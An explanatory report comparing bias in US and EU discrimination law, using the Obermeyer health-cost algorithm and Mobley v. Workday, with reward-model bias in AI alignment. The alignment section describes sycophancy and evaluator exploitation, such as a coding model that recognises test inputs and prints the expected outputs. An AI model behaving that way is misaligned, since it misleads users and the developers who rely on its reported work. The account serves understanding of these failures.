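# Bias in anti-discrimination law and bias in AI alignment research

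## What "bias" means in discrimination law and in alignment research

In statistics, bias is systematic error, as when a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy for everyone who steps on it. Two fields that deal with artificial intelligence use the word more narrowly. In anti-discrimination law, a decision is biased when it treats or affects people differently because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. In AI alignment, research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, a training signal is biased when it systematically rewards the wrong thing, such as flattery, length or whatever pleases the grader.

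A system can be biased in one sense but not the other. A chatbot that flatters every user equally is biased in the alignment sense, but a discrimination lawyer would have no claim to bring. A hiring program that perfectly predicts whom a company would have hired in the past makes no errors by the measure its engineers chose, but if the company used to reject women, the program will too. Both kinds of bias can also occur in the same system, such as the language models employers use to read job applications. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI brings both concerns into a single risk assessment. Lawyers and engineers who work on such systems use some of the same words, including "bias" and "proxy", to mean different things.

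### Protected characteristics, treatment and impact

A protected characteristic is a trait that the law forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American statute on employment discrimination, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. A federal agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces it. Separate federal acts cover disability and, for people aged 40 and over, age. European Union directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Traits that appear on no list are not protected. For example, an employer who rejects everyone with a long-winded writing style has not discriminated unless that style correlates with a listed trait.

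Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. For example, a haulage firm might refuse to hire women as drivers. Under Title VII, it is enough that the characteristic was a motivating factor, even if other factors also played a part. The statute has a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require a person of a certain religion, sex or national origin, but no such exception for race.

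The near equivalent of disparate treatment in European law is direct discrimination, which means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. American lawyers think of disparate treatment as intentional discrimination and look for evidence of the employer's reasons, but European courts do not require a discriminatory motive.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens a protected group disproportionately without adequate justification, even if nobody intended harm. The near equivalent in Europe is indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and whoever applies it cannot show that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Both include a justification test, so an unequal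 result alone never makes a rule unlawful.

### Griggs v. Duke Power and the three-step claim

American disparate-impact law goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until Title VII took effect in July 1965, the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other operating department. It then dropped that policy and required a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor. On the day the statute took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests to work outside Labor. The passing scores were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

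Neither requirement mentioned race, and the lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. But 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school by 1960, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a battery of tests that included the two Duke Power later let existing staff take in place of a diploma. The Court attributed the difference to the inferior education that Black workers had received in segregated schools.

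The company also had not shown that the requirements were connected with the work. A vice president testified that managers had thought they would generally improve the quality of the workforce, and nobody had studied whether they did. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to perform well and win promotions without diplomas. Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intent does not excuse tests that operate as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job. Employers may use tests, he wrote, but a test has to measure "the person for the job" rather than "the person in the abstract". The Justice Department has since contested how far this goes. In June 2026 it concluded that EEOC guidelines basing liability on effects alone violate the Constitution, as Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules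 unconstitutional*.

Title VII now sets out the claim in three steps, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) takes in order.

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by pointing to an alternative that has less disparate impact and serves the employer's legitimate needs, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

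If a warehouse requires applicants to lift 40 kilos and women pass at half the rate of men, the claimant satisfies the first step. If nothing in the warehouse weighs more than 20 kilos, the employer loses at the second step. If the loads do weigh 40 kilos, the employer has a defence, but can still lose at the third step if it knows that a cheap trolley would let anyone move them and keeps the lifting test anyway.

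Because the first step requires a "particular" practice, a claimant normally has to say which test or rule caused the disparity. An employer who proves that a given practice did not cause it need not justify that practice. As an exception, a court may treat a decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. That exception could matter for a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of inputs into one score.

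### The impact ratio

The first step needs a way of measuring disparity, and the usual one is the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through. Then:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If an employer advances 60 of 100 male applicants and 42 of 100 female applicants, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as "evidence of adverse impact", a phrase also used in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). The rule came after *Griggs*, but the figures in that case show a serious disparity. The ratio for Black men is 12/34, or 0.35, on high school completion, and 6/58, or 0.10, on the tests.

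The EEOC is trying to withdraw the guidelines that contain the rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that, according to the EEOC's own abstract, other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. The rule's arithmetic does not depend on the guidelines, and auditors use it well outside federal enforcement.

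The cutoff is crude because it ignores sample size. If three of five men and two of five women get through, the ratio is 0.67 and the employer fails, although one more successful woman would have made the rates equal. If 50% of 100,000 men and 41% of 100,000 women get through, the ratio is 0.82 and the employer passes, although chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis from Graz University of Technology, found that fixed thresholds flagged noise in small groups, such as those defined by race, gender and age together, and missed significant disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes replacing the single cutoff with a statistical test that adapts to group size, and stating the smallest disparity an auditor could hope to detect with the available data, which for some groups will be too limited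 to support a conclusion.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a background check, the ratio of pass rates is a comfortable 0.92, but women fail five times as often as men.

An employer who finds a bad ratio cannot fix it by changing employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, because Title VII forbids both. In *Ricci*, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had outscored minority candidates. The Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for believing that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. These rules are awkward for an engineer who thinks of fairness as a number to optimise. The legally safer course is usually to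 find a test that measures the job more closely and burdens the affected group less.

### Proxy discrimination

The simplest precaution against discrimination is to withhold the protected characteristic from the person or system making the decision. Computer scientists call this "fairness through unawareness". It works badly because other inputs, called proxy variables, look neutral but carry information about the characteristic. In a city with segregated housing, a postcode is a proxy for race. A gap of several years in a résumé can be a proxy for sex, and a graduation year is a very good proxy for age.

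Proxy discrimination is discrimination through such a variable. A landlord who screens out certain postcodes to keep Black tenants away is still engaging in disparate treatment. In machine learning, proxy discrimination more commonly happens without such a plan. An engineer trains a model on past decisions, and the model gives weight to postcode because it helps predict them. Ferrara gives the example of a credit model that raises a lender's overall profit but denies loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because the training data reflect an era of redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. If the lender did not intend to discriminate, an American claimant would usually have to frame this as disparate impact.

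A model can treat groups differently even when their selection rates match. It might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel. Ferrara and co-authors therefore look at explanations of individual decisions, which estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the score. They train a second model to predict a person's protected characteristic from those explanations alone. If it predicts better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently, whatever the impact ratio is.

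Not every correlation is suspect, though. Education may correlate with sex and also matter to the job, in which case removing it would make the model worse at its task. Whether a proxy variable is acceptable depends on the second step of the legal claim and on the employer's evidence that the variable measures something the work requires.

### How preference judgments become a reward

Alignment researchers start from a different problem, which is that nobody can write a formula for how helpful or truthful a chatbot's answer is. But people can read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers collect many of these choices from paid evaluators, users or other AI models, and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number called the reward. A higher reward is supposed to mean a better answer.

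The link between choices and numbers is usually a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the reward for answer A, r(B) is the reward for answer B, and P is the probability that an evaluator picks A. P depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the evaluator is equally likely to pick either answer, and if A's reward is higher by 1, the evaluator picks A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula.

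This procedure does not record why evaluators chose the answers they did. Suppose that evaluators who see two equally good answers pick the longer one 73% of the time because it looks more thorough. The reward model that best fits their choices will give the longer answer one extra point. That extra point correctly predicts the evaluators' choices, and a test on new choices by the same people would confirm it. It is an error only relative to the developer's goal, which was to reward quality. The reward is a proxy reward, a measurable score used to train a system in place of the goal its developers care about.

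### Why optimising a score magnifies its errors

Developers use the reward model as a training target, so small errors in it can do more damage than they would if it only graded a random sample of answers. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Over many rounds, this amounts to a search for whatever scores best.

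Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two vary independently with the same bell-shaped distribution around zero. For an answer picked at random, the average error is zero. If we generate ten answers and keep the one with the highest score, it is probably better than most, but its error probably also raised its score. On average, the winner's error is about 1.1 standard deviations with ten answers and about 1.8 with a hundred. Error makes up half of the winner's score on average, however many answers we generate, so the error grows in absolute size as the winning score rises.

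That case is mild because quality rises too. The problem is worse when the error follows a pattern that the chatbot can learn. Suppose the first three paragraphs improve an answer and each later one makes it slightly worse, but the reward model adds points for every paragraph. Up to the third paragraph, score and quality rise together, so nobody notices a problem. After that, training keeps making the answers longer because the score still rises, even though quality falls. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

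Another source of error is that the reward model has to extrapolate. It learned from evaluators' judgments of answers from an early version of the chatbot, but training moves the chatbot towards answers unlike any the evaluators saw. Developers commonly penalize the chatbot for straying too far from the starting model, which limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward model's scores.

Three patterns of error have their own names. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. For example, a user gives the wrong year for a historical event, the model agrees, and an evaluator who shares the mistake rewards the answer. Length preference is a reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher than their quality warrants. A high score for a long answer is not always an error, since a hard question may need a long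 answer. Evaluator exploitation, the broadest term, means scoring well by using flaws in the person or system that grades the work instead of doing the task well. For example, a coding model that must pass automatic tests might write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. The term applies even if the model has no plan and has only learned a habit that training happened to reward.

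### Two senses of "proxy"

Calling a feature a "bad proxy" can have opposite implications in the two fields. Discrimination lawyers worry that a proxy variable tracks a group too well, while alignment researchers worry that a proxy reward tracks the goal too poorly once a system has optimised it. If a postcode is a bad proxy for race, that may be reassuring, because the postcode gives a model little information with which to discriminate. If a reward is a bad proxy for helpfulness, that is a cause for concern.

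The two kinds of proxy also need different fixes. An employer using a proxy variable can remove it, replace it with one that reveals less about the group, or justify it by showing that it measures ability to do the job. A developer using a proxy reward needs to find one that stays closer to the goal under optimization, or optimize less strongly for it. Reducing the reward's correlation with a protected group would not reduce flattery or padding.

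The diploma requirement in *Griggs* was a proxy in both senses, since it was a poor stand-in for ability and carried a great deal of information about race. The Court's demand that a requirement relate to the job is close to an alignment researcher's question about whether a reward measures what it is meant to. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the question about any screening device under the Civil Rights Act is whether it measures what the job requires. She counts the law among the few legal incentives for making sure that automated hiring systems work as advertised.

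The legal and alignment meanings of "bias" overlap, but less than they seem to. Under Title VII, an employer has to defend a test's relevance only after a claimant has shown a disparity. If Duke Power's tests had been useless for predicting job performance but all groups had passed at the same rate, there would have been no disparate-impact claim. An employer who has to defend a test typically shows that its scores correlate with job performance in an existing group of workers or applicants. An alignment researcher would accept that evidence, then ask whether the correlation holds after a system has been trained for weeks to get high scores.

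### Four questions to put to a biased system

Whether an AI system is biased depends on the standard used to judge it. An impact ratio compares one group's outcomes with another's and can be calculated without knowing which decisions were correct. A reward model's accuracy is measured against evaluators' choices. Sycophancy is an error relative to the truth or the user's interests, which the evaluators may not have rewarded. A system can do well by any one of these standards and badly by the others.

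The two kinds of bias also differ in whom they harm. A discrimination claim requires that a decision has put people with a protected characteristic at a disadvantage. A model's flattery may harm every user a little, or a few users badly, with no pattern by race or sex. When a model exploits its evaluator, it sometimes harms the developer first, who pays for work that nobody did.

To test for bias, lawyers compare applicants from one group with applicants from another, under the same employer and the same practice. Alignment researchers more often compare two answers to one question, or the same model before and after training. They can't use these results to assess disparate impact without breaking them down by group.

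Finally, a measurement of bias depends on the data used. A bias audit, which checks a system's outcomes across protected groups, typically uses a fixed set of past applicants or prepared test cases, called an audit distribution. Once developers have trained a model to maximise a score, the model produces its own cases, called the policy-induced distribution, and these can differ from anything in the audit. A reward model that ranks answers correctly on the audit distribution may fail on the policy-induced distribution, where its errors do harm. Similarly, applicants who learn which résumés a screening program scores highly will rewrite theirs to match, so an impact ratio from last year's pool may not hold for this year's.

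## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick out the patients likely to need them most. In 2019 four researchers showed that one widely used product gave Black patients the same scores as much healthier white patients. The software did not use race, and it predicted cost, as its makers intended. The problem was its label, the outcome a model learns to predict from past examples. A discrimination lawyer and an alignment researcher would both object to that label, and replacing it would largely satisfy them both.

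### Patients with the same score

Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial algorithm works. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to one such algorithm's inputs, scores and training label, along with patients' medical records. Their data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

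The algorithm used one year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, to produce a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. This count depended on what doctors had diagnosed, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Using earlier studies, the researchers calculated that the gap in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

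To show how much this affected selection, they simulated replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows the size of the problem, but a hospital could not simply adopt the procedure, because it uses race explicitly and gives no place to a sick white patient who falls just below the threshold.

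### How an accurate prediction came to be biased

The program was meant to help the patients with the greatest health needs. Claims data don't measure need directly, but they record spending to the dollar, and sicker people generally cost more. The developers therefore used each patient's total medical spending in the following year as the label. Cost was the normal choice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

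Spending depends on the care people receive as well as on how ill they are. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, demands from jobs and children, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care.

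In an invented example, three patients compete for two places. A and C are white, and B is Black. A and B are equally ill, but B lives far from the clinic and sees specialists less often. C is healthier than both and sees specialists frequently.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Spending next year | Rank by spending | Rank by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $12,000 | 1 | tied 1 |
| B | 5 | $10,200 | 3 | tied 1 |
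| C | 3 | $11,000 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the algorithm predicts all three amounts exactly. A and C get the places, and B loses a place to a healthier patient. The algorithm does not need data on B's race to produce this result, because B's claims from last year show fewer appointments and lower costs. Better data or a better model would not help B, since the prediction is already correct.

This is why the usual checks missed the problem. The researchers tested for bias with a condition that statisticians call calibration:

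E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

R is the risk score, W and B stand for white and Black patients, and Y is the outcome someone wants the score to track. The equation holds when white and Black patients with the same score have the same average outcome. If Y is cost, it roughly holds. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. If Y is health, the equation fails badly. According to the paper, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

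Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, also found racial bias in the health indicators of a nationally representative survey, and showed that care-management models trained on those data inherited the bias.

### What happened when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, without using race, on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. For the patients with the top 3% of each model's scores, the table shows their share of each outcome and the percentage who were Black.

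| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions raised the Black share of selected patients from 14.1% to 26.7%. (The starting figure differs from the 17.7% in the simulation because this cost model was trained on the hospital's own patients, while the commercial algorithm used national data.) The three models were similarly accurate by ordinary measures, with the best capturing only three or four percentage points more of any of the three outcomes than the worst. A developer comparing only their accuracy would probably not have noticed that the choice of label nearly doubled the number of Black patients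 selected.

Doctors did not make up for the bad label. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of risk scores, keeping each band's actual enrollment rate, the share would have been 18.3%. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the rest of the model the same but training it on an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

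### Two accounts of the same fault

An alignment researcher would call spending a misspecified proxy reward. The developers wanted to find sick people, but they trained the model to predict bills, and the hospital then selected the patients with the highest scores. *No computation without representation* (2020), a paper on bias and diversity in computing, describes the case similarly, as a "mis-specified objective function". *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats it as an example of a wider problem in decision-support software, where the outcome people care about differs systematically from the label in the data. The comparison with a chatbot's reward model is imperfect because the algorithm predicted bills and did not learn to produce patients with higher ones, so further training would not have pushed its scores outside the range seen in its data.

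A discrimination lawyer would see a neutral criterion with a disparate impact. The disparity shows up only among patients with similar needs, much as an employment lawyer would want to compare qualified applicants. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically identified, so they were selected about one and a half times as often as white patients. By a simple impact ratio, white patients would have seemed to be at a disadvantage. But Black patients were much sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2, and should have been selected more often still.

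The hospital would probably argue that the program was partly meant to save money. This defence has some force, because the cost model captured 16.5% of total costs, while the model trained on chronic conditions captured 12.1%. But Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that these programs mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall. If so, avoidable cost is a better label even for a hospital that cares mostly about money, because the model trained on it captured more of the spending that the program might prevent. That model also selected more Black patients, so it is the sort of less discriminatory alternative a claimant would look for in a disparate-impact claim.

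Changing the label therefore resolves both complaints. The scores follow illness more closely, as the alignment researcher wanted, and fewer sick Black patients lose places to healthier white ones, without any adjustment of scores by race. Obermeyer and co-authors later gave the general advice to "focus on the target variable the algorithm is predicting" rather than on its inputs, in an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021). If the target is right, using race or postcode as an input may even help the model identify the people who need care.

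*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returned to the same case and found that, when only a proxy label is available, the choice of predictors affects which patients get into the program. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested one way to detect a biased label before deployment. It compared costs with chronic conditions as labels and reported that a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the less biased one.

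### If the label had been equally wrong for everyone

The two fields agree here because the error in the label was correlated with race. If patient B in the example had been white, B would still have lost a place to someone healthier, and the program would still have failed at its purpose, but there would be no racial disparity. Now suppose that across the hospital, Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill on average, but people with expensive treatments still scored higher than people with serious illnesses. The calibration equation would hold for health, and an auditor looking for racial disparities would find none.

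Part of the real algorithm's failure was of this kind. In the researchers' experiment, the top 3% of patients by predicted cost had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, while the top 3% by predicted illness had 14.8%. Selecting patients by cost therefore captured almost a third fewer of these conditions, a loss that a comparison between racial groups does not measure.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that estimates the risk of diabetes from age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index, using a doctor's diagnosis as the label. People who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so the model underestimates risk for every group, and most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If a developer corrected only the differences in error between groups, doctors would still screen too few people in every group.

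The count of chronic conditions is a better proxy for need than spending is, but it relies on diagnoses, so it probably misses some illness in patients who have trouble getting care.

### The vendor and the regulators since 2019

The product, which the paper did not name, was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). On October 25, 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, asking the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported that they called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". UnitedHealth replied, correctly, that the researchers had confirmed that its model was highly predictive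 of cost, "which is what it was designed to do", but this did not answer the regulators' complaint.

That December, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked two federal agencies and five large insurers what they were doing about bias in such software, according to *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias* in Becker's Hospital Review. It is unclear how New York's inquiry ended, or whether Optum put the new label into the product that hospitals use. The researchers wrote in 2019 that they were working unpaid with the manufacturer towards that change.

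In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services told insurers to test AI systems and outside data for disproportionate effects on demographic groups, and to look for a less biased alternative if they found such effects, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. The guidance covers underwriting and pricing, not the selection of patients for extra care.

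In 2024, the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs. The rule's section on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024) requires health-care providers to take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination from AI and other such tools, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*. Providers must identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. Impact Pro used age and sex, so a hospital might have had to examine it, but checking its inputs alone would not have revealed the problem with its label. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the rule that concern gender identity, as HHS (2026) explained in a June 2026 notice, but the section on decision tools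 remains.

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. HHS's Title VI regulations used to cover disparate impact, the legal theory that best fits this case, as well as disparate treatment. In July 2026, HHS (2026) announced a final rule ending disparate-impact liability under those regulations. The department issued the rule without notice and comment, and it took effect immediately, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. If researchers found the same cost label in a hospital today, the racial gap alone would not be enough for HHS to find a violation of its Title VI rules.

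## Mobley v. Workday and the state of disparate-impact law

HHS could remove disparate-impact liability from its own regulations, but for employment, Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in San Francisco, is testing how that law applies to AI. Workday sells personnel software, including features that compare applicants with job postings. The plaintiffs say these features disadvantage applicants because of race, sex, age or disability, which Workday denies. No court has decided who is right. The rulings so far concern whom the plaintiffs may sue, under which laws, and whether they may sue as a group.

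In the hospital case, researchers had the scores, the label and the patients' health records before they claimed the algorithm was biased. The applicants in *Mobley* sued without comparable data and are still trying to get it.

### Derek Mobley's complaint

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, filed the suit in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that matched contract work he was already doing there. Another company rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college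 for men, so software could have inferred his race and approximate age.

The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* explains that he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an "employment agency", a type of business the statutes cover. Mobley tried again, arguing that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. The EEOC supported him that April with a brief arguing that Workday could be liable, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

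### When a software vendor counts as an employer

Title VII and the federal laws against age and disability discrimination all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. On July 12, 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether the vendor uses people or software.

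Most software companies would still not be liable. Lin wrote that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and deletes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin also wanted to close a gap in the law. She asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Unless the vendor could be liable, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination when the employer didn't know.

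When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. This ruling therefore did not establish that Workday is an agent, and Workday can still try to prove that its customers make all the decisions. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because being aware that a tool harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. Mobley may ask to restore those claims if he finds evidence of intent.

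### The age claim and the California claims

On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other people can join by opting in. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020. It includes only those whose applications Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" but did not recommend, and only if the AI either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

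At this stage, the applicants needed only to plausibly allege a common complaint, and certification meant only that the court would notify others who might join. Workday objected that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice.

Courts disagree on whether the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets job applicants, as opposed to employees, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that it does not. Lin held in March 2026 that it does, as HR Dive reported, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If a higher court disagrees with her, the federal age claim will fail regardless of what the software did.

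By then the suit had three more named plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination. On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled on the claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she let the claims proceed even for people who live and apply for jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under California law, an agent is liable for its own conduct, so the applicants do not first have to prove that a particular employer broke the law.

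Lin also let one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, pursue a claim based on proxy variables. Hughes, who has asthma and survived cancer, alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it, so the ruling did not address whether such bias exists.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants, and on November 10 Workday opposed them. It also asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

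### Which practice, and did it cause the disparity?

A plaintiff claiming disparate impact must first identify a particular practice. Mobley's complaint described the practice broadly, as the use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants. Judge Lin accepted this in 2024 because Mobley had been rejected by so many employers in different industries that a common component of the tools seemed a plausible cause.

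The dispute now centres on three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job posting and an application and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features using different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Title VII's exception for processes whose parts cannot be separated is hard to apply to features that customers can switch on separately.

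The plaintiffs must then show that the practice caused a disparity. Suppose employers using one of the features advance 20% of applicants under 40 and 12% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.60. That gap alone does not show that the feature caused it, because recruiters might have favoured younger applicants anyway. But if the same employers advanced 20% and 18% before they switched the feature on, a ratio of 0.90, and their jobs and applicants have not changed, the feature is the likely cause.

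Workday says the plaintiffs have no comparable evidence for age. According to its filings, the data they obtained did not include age, and their expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday adds that the plaintiffs described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is a problem for the plaintiffs, but it does not rule out age bias in the software. It covers only people who joined the suit, not younger applicants, so it cannot show whether the gap between older and younger applicants was wider where a feature was on.

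Much of the evidence is unavailable to the plaintiffs. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a ruling of May 29, 2026, by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. Beeler let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data because Workday had no right to demand it from them, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. She did order Workday to hand over demographic reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire its employees.

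Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The plaintiffs cannot check this claim against the tests. Maatman and his co-authors, whose firm advises employers, recommend that companies put lawyers in charge of bias testing so that it is also shielded from plaintiffs. If companies follow that advice, courts will see less of the best evidence for either side.

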